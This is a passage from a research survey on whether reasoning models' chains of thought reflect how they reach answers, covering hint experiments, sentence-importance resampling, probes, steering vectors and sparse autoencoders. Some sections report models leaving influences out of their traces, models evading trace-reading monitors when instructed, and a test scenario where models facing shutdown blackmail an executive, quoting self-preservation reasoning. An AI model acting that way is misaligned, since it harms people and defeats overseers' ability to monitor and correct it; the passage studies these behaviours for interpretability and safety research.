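Young repeated the test on 12 open models, most of them newer, using 498 questions with and without the six kinds of hint. The hint influenced the answer in 10,276 of the 41,832 attempts. In those cases, the rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Training method and model family predicted this rate better than model size did.

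The exact rates depend on the classification method. Three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The difference between traces and final answers is much larger, with a keyword search finding acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the answers, so traces are still the better text to label.

Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested how a less obvious influence, a cue about the user's own leanings, affects 15 open models, including DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.6. The prompt contains the cue and asks for the model's view on questions such as whether a county should resettle Afghan refugees. The cue appears in either the user's message or a tool's output, and is either a plain summary of the preference or raw material,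 such as emails, from which the model has to infer it.

One judge reads only the trace and decides whether the model states that it will tailor its answer. Another reads only the answer. If F is the share of answers that follow the preference, and V is the share of those whose traces state the decision, the rate of unstated tailoring is:

U = F × (1 − V)

For example, if F is 0.5 and V is 0.4, U is 0.3. In all 15 models, V was lower for tool outputs than for user messages, and lower for raw material than for summaries. The drop in V from user messages to tool outputs ranged from 0.08 for GLM 5.2 to 0.77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Prompting models to attribute each piece of information to its source narrowed the gap in U between the two channels for seven models and widened it for four.

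Some of these apparent omissions may be answers that matched the preference by coincidence, with no influence to report in the trace. F was between 0.43 and 0.58 in every condition, and a model that ignored the cues and always took the same side would score 0.5, because each scenario appears equally often with a cue for either side. If models take less notice of raw emails than of a plain summary, coincidences would also explain part of the difference between the two. Gema and colleagues exclude cases in which the model took a firm position without any cue, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

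They also had GPT-5.6-Luna estimate how far each answer had been tailored. Giving it the trace as well as the prompt and answer raised its AUC by at most 0.019, to between 0.71 and 0.73. A capable reader could therefore learn very little about this kind of influence from the trace that it couldn't learn from the answer. Models can also leave things out of their traces because they were instructed to. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that models of this class could evade monitors that read their traces, largely in tests where they were told to do so.

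### What an unmentioned hint does to a trace

A trace that leaves out an influence can still contain the reasoning that led to the answer. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, showed this with a distilled R1 model and hints that favoured a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)." They picked 40 questions on which the hint worked, and for each question they chose one trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They cut each trace after every sentence, placed the text before the cut under the same question without the hint, and had the model continue it 100 times.

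As Macar and colleagues transplanted more of the trace into a prompt without the hint, the model reached the hinted answer more often, and the increase was usually gradual. The sentences themselves must therefore have carried the hint's influence. They call this nudged reasoning, in which the hint biases many small choices about which facts to recall and when to reconsider.

Hinted models also wrote "Wait" 30% less often. A backtracking label would correctly show that the model reconsidered less, but not that a hint was the reason.

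### Testing whether a sentence matters

To find steps that make no difference, Bogdan and colleagues regenerate a trace with and without a given sentence:

1. They keep the trace up to and including the sentence, have the model continue 100 times and record the answers.
2. They cut the trace just before the sentence and again have the model continue 100 times.
3. From the second set, they drop the continuations that begin with a sentence of much the same meaning, as measured by embeddings.
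4. They compare the two distributions of answers.

If p(a) is the share of continuations with the sentence that give answer a, and q(a) is the share without it, the sentence's importance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

importance = Σ q(a) × ln(q(a) / p(a))

It is 0 when the sentence makes no difference to the answers. The problem of how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has is an example, with invented figures. The right answer is 19, and the tempting wrong one is 20.

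| Continuations | Answer 19 | Answer 20 |
|---|---|---|
| With the sentence | 80% | 20% |
| Without it, all 100 | 50% | 50% |
| Without it, the 60 that begin differently | 30% | 70% |

The importance is 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.2), or about 0.58. Using all 100 continuations would give only 0.22, because the removed sentence reappears immediately in 40 of them. If removing the sentence had lowered the share of right answers only from 80% to 78%, its importance would be about 0.001.

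In the real trace for this problem, the model's chance of success fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12 as it pursued the answer 20. It rose sharply at sentence 13, which Bogdan and colleagues quote: "Alternatively, maybe I can calculate the value of 66666₁₆ in decimal". This sentence leads the model to the calculation that gives 19. The older method of interrupting the model and demanding an immediate answer doesn't detect the sentence's importance, because the model hasn't done the calculation yet.

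The test used 20 traces from a distilled R1 model with 14 billion parameters. Planning made up 15.5% of sentences, and uncertainty management, which includes re-evaluation and backtracking, made up 14.0%. Both were more important on average than recalled facts or calculation, which was the largest category at 32.7%. A distilled model with 8 billion parameters showed a similar pattern. This is encouraging for strategy labels, which are meant to capture steps like planning and backtracking.

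Sentences that check earlier work had lower importance, so a high number of them in a trace is weak evidence of how the model arrived at its answer. Checking can still be useful when it finds no error and leaves the answer unchanged.

The same method can measure how one sentence affects later ones. In a trace about how many more 4s than 8s appear in the page numbers of a 488-page book, a plan to count the 4s in the units place made the model 39 percentage points more likely to write that it was starting with the 4s. The remark "Wait, that seems quite a large difference" made it 32 points more likely to say that it would go through each step again. Despite this re-evaluation, the trace still ended with a wrong answer, because the model had counted 48 fours in the units place instead of 49.

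The model solved each of the ten problems behind these traces between 25% and 75% of the time. On a problem it always solves, almost any single sentence would score near zero, so the averages can't be carried over to easy questions. The test also takes a lot of compute, since a trace of 144 sentences needs about 14,400 continuations, or twice that if both sets are generated afresh for every sentence. *Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?* reports that probes on a model's activations can predict which sentences are important with much less compute.

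### Stated motives with little effect

Removing a sentence once can make it seem less important than it is, because the model may express the same idea later. Macar and colleagues therefore keep regenerating until the idea appears nowhere in the trace, then compare the answers.

They applied this to a scenario in which a model working as a company's email assistant learns that an executive is about to shut it down and is having an affair. They collected traces ending in blackmail from four reasoning models. Some traces contained sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", and a judge asked to name the motive would probably choose self-preservation.

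These sentences were the easiest kind to eliminate, taking about one to four attempts. Their importance was only 0.001 to 0.003, which would be a shift of two or three points in the two-answer example above. Sentences that laid out a plan for the blackmail mattered more.

The threat of shutdown was in the prompt throughout, so it could have shaped the plan whether or not the model wrote about its survival. The experiment shows that stating the motive changed little. Testing the motive itself would require removing the threat from the prompt. Macar and colleagues also do not call their result definitive, since what a model writes may not match what it represents internally.

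### Should anyone read a trace as thinking?

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should stop treating traces as a view of a model's thinking, and prefer the neutral term "intermediate tokens". Reinforcement learning typically rewards the final answer and ignores the text before it, so that text need not be a valid argument. Phrases such as "aha" may simply imitate human writing in the training data. The paper criticises, among other work, Gandhi and colleagues' research on cognitive behaviours and Marjanović and colleagues' reading of R1's traces.

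Their main evidence comes from mazes, because R1's long monologues are too hard to check. They trained models on mazes solved by A*, a standard search algorithm. Each example contained a maze, a log of the search and the resulting path. A program could check every step of the logs the models produced. The models often produced an invalid log followed by a correct path.

The researchers then swapped logs between mazes, so each training example paired a maze with an unrelated log. Models trained on these examples solved mazes at least as well as before. Accuracy fell only when the training data mixed correct and swapped logs, which suggests that a consistent format helped more than the content. Further reinforcement learning made the models trained on swapped logs more accurate, but their logs remained almost entirely invalid. *Beyond Semantics* (2025), from the same line of research, concludes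 that forcing traces to be meaningful is unnecessary if the goal is performance.

Kambhampati and colleagues found something similar with ordinary language. They fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models to answer questions, using examples that all had correct final answers but either correct or incorrect intermediate steps. The models trained on incorrect steps were more accurate.

These experiments show that a valid trace isn't necessary for a right answer. They are weaker evidence that the traces of reasoning models do nothing. The maze models learned to imitate logs chosen by the researchers, whereas reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts favours whatever text tends to precede right answers. In Gandhi and colleagues' experiment, placeholder text didn't help Llama, but examples of the four behaviours did, even when their answers were wrong. So the type of step may matter even when the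 steps are incorrect. The miscounted page numbers show that an incorrect step can also cause an answer.

The two camps disagree less than the position paper's title suggests. Kambhampati and colleagues exempt research on how the tokens help the model, citing *Thought Anchors* as an example. They reject offering the tokens to users as an explanation, and report that seeing a trace made people more likely to accept an answer even when it was wrong.

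The best reply to them is that difficult tasks require a model to write down intermediate results. A model computes each token with a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a limited number of consecutive steps before it has to write a result in the text and read it back. In the base-16 trace, for instance, the model first wrote out the decimal value, 419,430, and then used it to get 19. Macar and colleagues rely on this argument when they say that a model must state its goals and conclusions in complex scenarios. Copying a hinted answer doesn't take a long calculation, which may be why hint experiments find so many omissions.

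It is hard to know which tasks are difficult enough for the argument to apply. Models found paths through mazes after writing logs that belonged to other mazes, even though the task looks difficult enough. The argument also covers only what the model needs for later steps. Those steps require the number 419,430 to be in the text, but not an accurate account of why the model chose to convert to decimal. The argument therefore supports labels for calculations and subgoals better than it supports a label such as "hypothesis-driven", which describes the attitude behind them.

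### Labels for prediction and labels for intervention

A label can predict an answer without identifying its cause. Macar and colleagues found an extreme case when they had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview job applicants. Traces containing "Therefore, the answer is no" ended in rejection 99% of the time, but the sentence had almost no effect on the decision because the earlier text had already determined it. Remarks that a candidate was overqualified also predicted rejection, but they did make it more likely, so changing them could change the decision.

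The same experiment shows how much information a trace can contain about an influence it never mentions. The team compared identical résumés under names typical of Black women and of white men. Traces in such tests almost never mention ethnicity or gender, but the names changed which arguments the model wrote. Averaged over eight résumés, differences in which sentences appeared accounted statistically for 77.5% of the names' effect on the decision, although the link was significant for only five of the eight. Labeling those arguments could therefore help predict the biased decisions but give a misleading reason for them.

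A strategy label is useful for prediction if it correlates with the outcome on new questions. But choosing an intervention requires an experiment that changes the strategy and measures the effect on the answers, as Liang and colleagues did with their hints.

The result also depends on how researchers change the trace. To discourage blackmail, Macar and colleagues inserted handwritten sentences that expressed doubt or ethical concerns, but these barely changed how often it occurred. They then regenerated the trace from the same point until the model itself produced a sentence with the intended meaning. This had much larger effects and eliminated blackmail in some cases. The model carried on as if nothing had changed after 24.5% of the handwritten sentences, compared with 11.4% of its own. A strategy that seems to have little effect when researchers insert it may therefore still affect the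 answer when the model generates it.

A similar test would work for the CoT Encyclopedia's criteria. Researchers could find the sentence where the model commits to a bottom-up approach, regenerate the trace from there until the model plans a top-down one, and compare how often each plan leads to the right answer.

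## Finding strategies in a model's activations

A chain of thought may not show how the model reached its answer, so some researchers look for strategies in the model's activations, which are closer to the computation.

### Probes and steering vectors

Reasoning models are transformers, networks that pass every token through a stack of layers. A token enters as a list of numbers. Each layer reads the list, along with information about earlier tokens, and adds an update to it:

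hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + updateₗ

Here hₗ is the list after layer l. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. It has 1,536 numbers per token in the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. The total after the last layer determines the probability of each possible next token.

A probe is a small classifier that reads h. A common kind has the same form as LOT's classifier, with learned weights w and a learned constant b:

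P(backtracking) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

A steering vector changes the activations instead of reading them. The usual recipe compares two averages and adds the difference during generation:

u = (average h when the model backtracks) − (average h in general)

h′ = h + αu

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α should make the behaviour rarer.

Suppose each token's activation has only two numbers, averaging (4, 1) when the model backtracks and (1, 1) in general. Then u is the difference, (3, 0). A probe with w = (1, 0) and b = −2 estimates a 12% chance of backtracking from the activation (0, 2). Adding u changes the activation to (3, 2) and raises the estimate to 73%. Researchers still have to check whether the steered model backtracks in what it writes, because a probe can respond to information the model never uses.

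### Vectors for labelled behaviours

In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues read 100 traces by R1 and 100 answers by GPT-4o, then chose six behaviours to label: initialising, deduction, adding knowledge, testing examples, expressing uncertainty and backtracking. GPT-4o labelled these behaviours in traces from distilled R1 models on 500 tasks that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written for the study.

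One example is a riddle about something that has cities but no houses and rivers but no water. The answer is a map. GPT-4o labelled the remark "Rivers are defined by flowing water" as adding knowledge and "Maybe it's a dry riverbed" as testing an example. The riverbed remark is missing from the original response printed in the paper, so either the team shortened that response or GPT-4o added text while copying it. Added text would be a problem because the method has to match each label to an exact position in the trace.

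The team then made the vectors in three steps:

1. For each labelled passage, they averaged the activations of the token just before it and of the passage itself, up to ten tokens. They included the token before because the model may already be turning to the new behaviour there.
2. They subtracted the average activation over the full dataset. This gave one vector per behaviour and layer, which they scaled to the size of a typical activation.
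3. They estimated how much each vector would change the model's next-token predictions and chose a layer where the effect was large.

Running the model again for every vector and layer would take a lot of compute, so the third step uses an approximation:

effect ≈ u · ∂L/∂h

L measures how far the predictions move, and ∂L/∂h is the rate at which L changes as the activations h change. The effect peaked in the middle layers, such as layer 12 of 32 in the distilled Llama model. The team ruled out early layers where the vectors closely resembled the embeddings of particular tokens.

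On 50 new tasks, adding the vectors made backtracking, uncertainty and example testing more common, and subtracting them made these behaviours rarer. The vectors for uncertainty and backtracking pointed in moderately similar directions, which makes sense because models often express doubt before changing their approach.

GPT-4o also counted the behaviours in the steered traces, and the team acknowledges that it mislabelled some passages. A vector that only made the model write "Wait" more often could therefore look like a vector for backtracking. The experiment measured how often the behaviours occurred, so it doesn't show whether more backtracking leads to better answers.

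The same approach can show where a behaviour comes from. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) found a direction in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, a base model trained to predict text but not trained further for reasoning. Adding this direction to the activations of the model's distilled reasoning version makes it backtrack, but adding it to the base model does not. They think the base model already tracks something that should prompt backtracking, and that the reasoning model has learned to act on it. They tested whether this was uncertainty, but the result was unclear. Ward and colleagues call their findings an existence proof, and evidence from one direction in one model supports little more than that.

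### Letting an SAE choose the categories

A vector from labelled examples can only represent a behaviour that somebody thought to label. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds directions without labels. It learns a dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation x as a combination of a few of them:

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_enc))

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

loss = |x − x̂|²

W_enc and W_dec are tables of learned weights, and b_enc and b_dec are learned constants. The first line scores every direction and sets all but the K highest scores to zero. The second line multiplies each remaining direction by its score and adds the results, and training makes this sum as close to x as possible. If x is (3, 4) and the dictionary contains (0.6, 0.8), that direction with a score of 5 reproduces x. Other SAEs replace the fixed K with a penalty in the loss for each direction they use.

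SAEs for language models often have tens of thousands of directions. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues use between 5 and 50 in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (ICML 2026). They expect a model to have only a modest number of basic reasoning behaviours, and having few directions forces the SAE to capture the broadest differences between sentences. They set K to 3, so each sentence can combine up to three behaviours.

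For each reasoning model, the team collected about 430,000 sentences from its traces on 12,102 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They averaged the activations over each sentence and trained the SAE on these averages. The SAE grouped the sentences into categories, one for each direction. For each category, the judge model, OpenAI's o4-mini, read 100 of the sentences that activated the direction most strongly and 100 random ones from the same category, then wrote a title and description.

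The names still depend on the judge, which is told that the sentences share a role in the reasoning and asked for their precise cognitive function. When a person named 15 categories without seeing the judge's titles, 8 of the names matched the judge's, 6 matched partly and 1 did not. In the partial matches, the person tended to name a subject and the judge a way of reasoning. For one category, the person wrote "Calculate physical properties" and the judge, o4-mini, wrote "Applying Known Formulas". Venhoff and colleagues interpret this as the judge identifying the deeper pattern. But a judge told to find a cognitive function will probably name one even if the sentences have only their subject in common.

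To choose the layer and the number of categories, the team averaged three scores, all from GPT-4.1-mini:

- Consistency measures whether the judge can tell from a category's description which sentences belong to it. It is the F1 score, 2PR / (P + R), where P is the share of accepted sentences that belong and R is the share of belonging sentences that the judge accepts.
- Completeness is a rating of how well each sentence fits its assigned category.
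- Independence is the share of category pairs that the judge considers clearly different.

Scores generally rose with the number of categories but levelled off at 10 to 20 when the team analysed all nine reasoning models together. For individual models, the team chose 5 to 15 categories. The scores are only moderately reliable because the judges' agreement with people was 0.45 to 0.52 overall, though it was much higher for clearly defined categories.

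SAEs can also learn different directions when trained from different random seeds. To test this, the team retrained a 15-direction SAE five times and paired up the directions between every two runs. They counted a pair as a match if its cosine similarity exceeded 0.7. On average, 93.3% of the directions matched (14 of 15), compared with about 30% in earlier work on large SAEs.

That is encouraging, but the appendix also reports that the directions within an SAE tended to have similarities near 1. If they all point in nearly the same direction, a direction from one run will match almost any direction from another. A few pairs failed the test, so the 15 directions can't all have been alike. Reporting the similarity of directions that were not paired up would give a baseline for the 93.3%. The test also covers only one SAE for one model.

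### A base model with borrowed timing

Venhoff and colleagues used the categories to ask what a reasoning model has learned that its base model lacks. They distinguished learning how to carry out a behaviour from learning when to use it. If the base model has already learned how, it should reason much better once something else determines when to use each behaviour. To test this, they built a hybrid in which the reasoning model determines when to steer the base model, which writes the text.

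The hybrid needs one steering vector per category. Difference-of-means vectors might not be strong enough to cause a behaviour, so the team trained the vectors directly:

1. The reasoning model writes traces for 9,794 questions.
2. The base model reads them and predicts each next token. The team marks the positions where its top prediction differs from what the reasoning model wrote.
3. At each marked position, the SAE assigns a category from the reasoning model's activations.
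4. Training adjusts that category's vector so that the base model becomes more likely to predict the reasoning model's token.

A small network learns how strongly to apply the vector at each position. For category c, the base model's activations become:

h′ = h + α(h, c) × V_c

The base model's own weights never change. To answer a new question, the hybrid then repeats these steps for every token:

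1. Both models read the text so far and predict the next token.
2. If they agree, the hybrid writes that token.
3. If they disagree, the SAE picks the most active category in the reasoning model's activations.
4. The hybrid adds that category's vector to the base model's activations, and the base model writes the token.

One MATH-500 problem is to find the largest possible |a| + |b| + |c| when the quadratic ax² + bx + c stays between −1 and 1 for every x from 0 to 1. The hybrid first got 1, wrote that this seemed too low, tried a = 8, b = −8 and c = 1, and reached the right answer, 17. The unsteered base model failed. Venhoff and colleagues say the steering induced the self-checking. But the six categories that triggered steering in this trace have names such as "Performing Calculations" and "Problem Decomposition", and none is about checking. Perhaps the base model started checking by itself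 once its solution looked different, or perhaps the vectors have effects that their names don't describe.

The main result is how much of the gap between the two models the hybrid closes:

recovery = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning model − base)

These are the results on MATH-500. The ORZ models are Open-Reasoner-Zero, which its developers trained from Qwen2.5 base models with reinforcement learning alone.

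| Reasoning model | Training | Base | Hybrid | Reasoning model's score | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORZ-0.5B | Reinforcement learning | 27.3% | 36.2% | 36.6% | 95% |
| ORZ-1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 39.1% | 55.2% | 58.6% | 83% |
| ORZ-7B | Reinforcement learning | 63.9% | 75.7% | 87.6% | 50% |
| ORZ-32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | Distillation | 66.5% | 68.1% | 93.4% | 6% |
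| R1-Distill-8B | Distillation | 32.3% | 33.1% | 94.0% | 1% |
| R1-Distill-14B | Distillation | 63.4% | 69.5% | 97.0% | 18% |
| R1-Distill-32B | Distillation | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |
| QwQ-32B | Both | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% |

Across this and two other sets of maths problems, the average recovery was about 76% for the models trained by reinforcement learning. The paper gives 11% for the distilled models, but the figures in its table average 8.5%. The average would be 11% if QwQ were included or if one of the three benchmarks were left out. The difference between the groups is very large with either figure.

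Percentages make some of the contrast look larger than it is. The ORZ-0.5B hybrid gained 9 points out of a 9-point gap, while the R1-Distill-14B hybrid gained 6 out of a 34-point gap. Comparing ORZ-32B with R1-Distill-32B avoids this problem because the two share a base model and have similar scores. Their hybrids gained 20.7 and 5.4 points, respectively.

The team also removed parts of the hybrid for two ORZ models. With the full hybrid, recovery on two benchmarks was about 77%. When the category was chosen at random, recovery fell to 20–28%. When random directions replaced the learned vectors, the hybrid did worse than the base model. The hybrid's performance therefore depends on both the learned vectors and applying the right one. A single vector for all positions, trained in the same way, would be a useful further control to show how much the categories add.

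### Does reinforcement learning teach only when to reason?

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use behaviours its base model already has, while distillation also installs new ones. This makes sense because reinforcement learning rewards a model's own attempts, so it can only strengthen what the model sometimes does. Distillation trains a model to imitate a teacher, which may reason in ways the model never has. The conclusion also fits the higher recovery of the larger distilled models, since a larger base model may already have more of the teacher's behaviours.

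They reach this conclusion by elimination. They argue that both groups of reasoning models score well and have SAE categories of similar quality, so the difference must come from the vectors. But their evidence for similar quality is a chart that rescales each model's scores separately, from its worst result to its best, so it can't show whether one model's categories are better than another's.

Some appear to have been worse. On MATH-500, 99% of the steering in R1-Distill-14B's hybrid used just two categories, "Problem Restatement" (82%) and "Metacognitive Markers" (17%). It is hard to believe that four-fifths of the points where the two models differed were about restating the problem. The SAE was trained on averages over whole sentences, but the hybrid applies it to single tokens, which may work better for some models than for others. If the hybrid misclassifies what the reasoning model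 is doing, low recovery is weak evidence about the base model's abilities.

The team's other evidence is that the trained vectors predicted the ORZ models' tokens better than the distilled models' tokens. This could mean that the ORZ models are more predictable, as reinforcement learning tends to make a model's responses more alike. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that a base model began 16 responses to the same problem in an average of 15.6 different ways, compared with 3.2 after reinforcement learning. The evidence also depends on the same vectors as the recovery figures, so the two are not independent, although the paper suggests they are. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that the low recovery for distilled models could come from the way they trained the vectors.

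A hybrid can also close much of the gap without using strategy categories or vectors. Zhang, Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with reinforcement learning, which raised its accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then had the base model generate the text, but used the trained model's token wherever the two models' top predictions differed. This replaced about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Making the base model start with "Alright" recovered 35% of the gain by itself.

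This agrees with the view that reinforcement learning changes a few important decisions. But it weakens Venhoff and colleagues' argument that steering can't work by favouring particular words because it affects so few tokens. They trained their vectors to make the reasoning model's next word more likely, and a few well-placed words can change everything that follows. Trying the token replacement on a distilled model could help explain the low recovery, because if it recovered most of the gap there too, the problem would probably be a weakness of the vectors.

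Differences in prompting may also explain part of the gap. In the hybrid experiment, the base model saw only the question in a plain question-and-answer format, while the reasoning models were also told to reason step by step. The team left this instruction out of the base model's prompt so that any reasoning would come from the vectors. But *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) reports that fixing the first two tokens of the base model Olmo-3-7B's response, a paragraph break and "Okay", raised its accuracy on MATH-500 from 42% to 78%. The version trained with reinforcement learning scored 75%.

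Both 32-billion-parameter hybrids use the same base model, so a better prompt would raise its score for both and can't explain why one recovered more than the other. But it also means the ORZ vectors may mostly act like a good opening, getting the base model to write out a solution in a style it already knows.

Wang and colleagues also traced where that style comes from. "Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces in the data from a late stage of Olmo's training. When they replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a sample of this data and retrained the model on it, starting a response with "Chicken" raised accuracy from 2.4% to 37.2%. So a base model may be able to reason partly because its developers have already trained it on reasoning traces. That would make it harder to separate a base model's own behaviours from those that distillation installs.

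*Select and Improve* (2026) offers a more controlled test of what reinforcement learning adds, comparing models that first learned forward reasoning, backward reasoning or both from examples. On harder problems, the models with only one strategy levelled off at about 60% and 50% accuracy, while the model with both quickly passed 95%. This supports the idea that choosing between known strategies is important. But backward reasoning also became much more accurate during reinforcement learning, so the training improved both how the model chose a strategy and how well it carried one out.

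### How the result changed between versions

In October 2025, Venhoff and colleagues reported that a hybrid recovered up to 91% of the gap, and concluded that models acquire most reasoning mechanisms before any training for reasoning. The final version of their paper limits this claim to reinforcement learning. A January 2026 survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, repeats the idea that base models already have these reasoning abilities.

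The groups also changed. An earlier conference abstract lists five models trained by reinforcement learning and four distilled ones. The fifth was presumably QwQ, which the final version puts in its own category because its developers first trained it on demonstrations. This is reasonable, but excluding QwQ raises the headline average for reinforcement learning from 65% to 76%.

The scores depend on the set-up. For the smallest distilled pair in the 2025 version, the base model scored 83.8% on GSM8K and the reasoning model scored 80.8%, so there was no gap to recover. In the final version, the same models scored 74.0% and 90.8%.

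In *Reproducibility Report for 'Base Models Know How to Reason'*, Nasvytis (2025) tried to reproduce the earlier result for this pair but could not match the published numbers. The hybrid scored 59.4% and the base model 78.4%, whereas the original study had found a difference of only three points. Nasvytis checked the answers with a program rather than a judge model, and in a small trial the program had rejected correct answers from the hybrid because of their format. The main finding in the final version of the original study concerns the ORZ models, which Nasvytis didn't cover.

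### Reflection and confidence without labelled training data

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*, also train an SAE on steps of a trace. Their method, RISE, differs from Venhoff and colleagues' mainly in that it uses 2,048 directions and represents each step by the activations at the line break that ends it, instead of an average over the step. The main experiments use R1-Distill-1.5B and its traces for 500 maths problems.

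The SAE learns without labels, but the team needed labels to find out what its directions mean. GPT-5 labelled each step as reflection (re-examining earlier work), backtracking or other. The team then found the directions most active in reflection steps, dropped those also active in backtracking, and averaged the rest. Directions for the same behaviour lay close together, while those for other steps were more spread out.

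To steer the model, they strengthened or weakened whatever amount of the reflection direction w was already present:

h′ = h + β(w · h)w

With w scaled to length 1, β = −1 removes the direction completely and β = 1 doubles it. These are the numbers of reflection steps on AIME 2025:

| β | −1.5 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection steps | 58.6 | 73.6 | 90.5 | 131.0 | 166.9 |

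The paper's formula for this test has the opposite sign, but its examples show that subtracting the direction reduces reflection. The effect is steady, in the expected direction, and also appears on the science questions in GPQA-Diamond, although the SAE was trained only on maths. But completely removing the direction eliminated only 19% of the reflection steps, so most reflection doesn't depend on it.

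The team changed the activations at the end of each step, after the model's last layer, where they are used only to choose the next token. The vector can therefore act only by changing the first token of the next step, for example by making "Wait" more or less likely. This is still useful for steering, since the rest of the step follows from how it begins, but the steering effect is weak evidence that the direction represents reflection rather than the words that introduce it.

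RISE can also search for directions that serve a chosen goal. The team searched for directions that made the model most certain of its next token and called them confidence vectors. Steering with them cut reflection steps on AIME 2025 from 90.5 to 33.8 and backtracking steps from 35.5 to 5.9. Accuracy fell from 23.3% to 20.0%, a difference of one question out of 30. The most common words at the start of a step changed from "Wait" and "Alternatively" to numbers and other parts of calculations. When the team learned a separate mix of three confidence vectors for each problem, accuracy rose by up to 4.66 points and the model used up to 13.69% fewer tokens.

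Like Minegishi and colleagues' clustering of activations into 200 groups, the method finds structure first and interprets it later. An SAE has the advantage that it can represent a step as a combination of several directions instead of assigning it to a single group.

### Strategy or vocabulary?

The most serious criticism of this research is that the directions may represent words that often accompany reasoning, rather than reasoning itself. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) explain why SAEs might favour such words. An SAE can use only a few directions at a time. If reasoning traces share one stable cue, such as "Wait", but otherwise vary in many ways, the SAE needs one direction to represent the cue and many to represent everything else, so it tends to keep the cue and lose the rest.

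To test this, they took SAEs for several models and selected the 100 directions that best separated reasoning traces from ordinary web text. For each direction, they found the tokens that activated it most and inserted a few of these tokens into ordinary text. The insertions noticeably activated between 45% and 90% of the directions, depending on the model, layer and dataset, even though no reasoning had been added.

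Ma and colleagues then examined 248 of the directions that had not responded. For each one, Gemini 3 Pro guessed what it detected, wrote text that contained no reasoning but should activate it, and rephrased reasoning so that it should not activate it. Gemini succeeded for every direction. Many of the directions responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given". Strengthening three of the top directions in one model lowered its accuracy on GPQA from 37.9% to between 13.6% and 33.3%.

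The test is strict because Gemini had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples, so even a direction that usually tracks reasoning could fail. Ma and colleagues also looked for one direction that represents reasoning as a whole, but a model could spread this information over many directions. They acknowledge that their results don't rule this out.

They also tested much larger SAEs than Venhoff and colleagues', with 16,384 directions or more in the main experiments. Averaging over a sentence should make a single word less important, so the small SAEs may be less vulnerable. But the descriptions of their categories also list typical phrases. In the taxonomy for ORZ-0.5B, for example, "Stating Known Equations" covers sentences with phrases such as "is given by" and "is equal to". A direct test would be to rewrite these sentences without the phrases and check whether the SAE still puts them in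 the same category. The concern is stronger for RISE, because searching for words like "Wait" and "Alternatively" gave the same label as the judge models for more than 85% of steps.

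## How text-based and activation-based methods compare

To get a model to backtrack, a researcher can ask for it in words or add a direction to the model's activations. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried both on the same partial traces in *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*. Several teams have also compared probes with people, classifiers and judge models that read the text, but mostly for predicting outcomes such as an unsafe response or a wrong answer, rather than strategies.

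### Four ways to induce a strategy

Fang and colleagues chose backtracking and four other strategies:

- Problem understanding restates the problem or clarifies its conditions.
- Procedural planning sets a subtask or outlines the next steps.
- Multi-perspective verification checks a conclusion by another method or on specific cases.
- Hypothesis reasoning makes an assumption to see where it leads.

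They had two models, Qwen3-8B and the distilled R1 model based on Llama, continue partial traces for 512 tokens with and without steering. They compared four methods:

- Logit boosting raises the scores of a few keywords. A model computes a score, or logit, for every possible next token and turns the scores into probabilities.
- Inserted instructions are sentences that a person writes and places in the middle of the trace.
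- Contrast vectors are steering vectors made from labelled passages, as in Venhoff and colleagues' first study.
- SAE-Steering, the team's own method, adds a single direction from an SAE's dictionary.

The SAE has 65,536 directions, far too many to try one by one, so SAE-Steering picks a direction in two stages. The first stage estimates how much each direction f would raise the score of each token w:

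contribution = f · u_w

Here u_w is the list of weights the model uses to compute the score of w. A direction passes this stage if at least two of the ten tokens it raises most are keywords for the strategy, each with a contribution above 0.1. For backtracking, the keywords are "earlier", "previous", "initial" and "back". The stage needs only one matrix multiplication and removes over 99% of the directions, leaving 143 for the Llama model and 357 for Qwen3-8B.

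The second stage tests each remaining direction on 50 traces from old AIME problems. GPT-4o compares the continuations with and without steering, and the direction that most often strengthens the strategy is selected.

The trials are necessary because a direction that responds to a strategy may not produce it. Of the directions that passed the first stage, 61% worked in the Llama model and 52% in Qwen3-8B. An earlier method, ReasonScore, picks the directions most active on reasoning keywords, and only 33% of its choices worked in the Llama model and 27% in Qwen3-8B.

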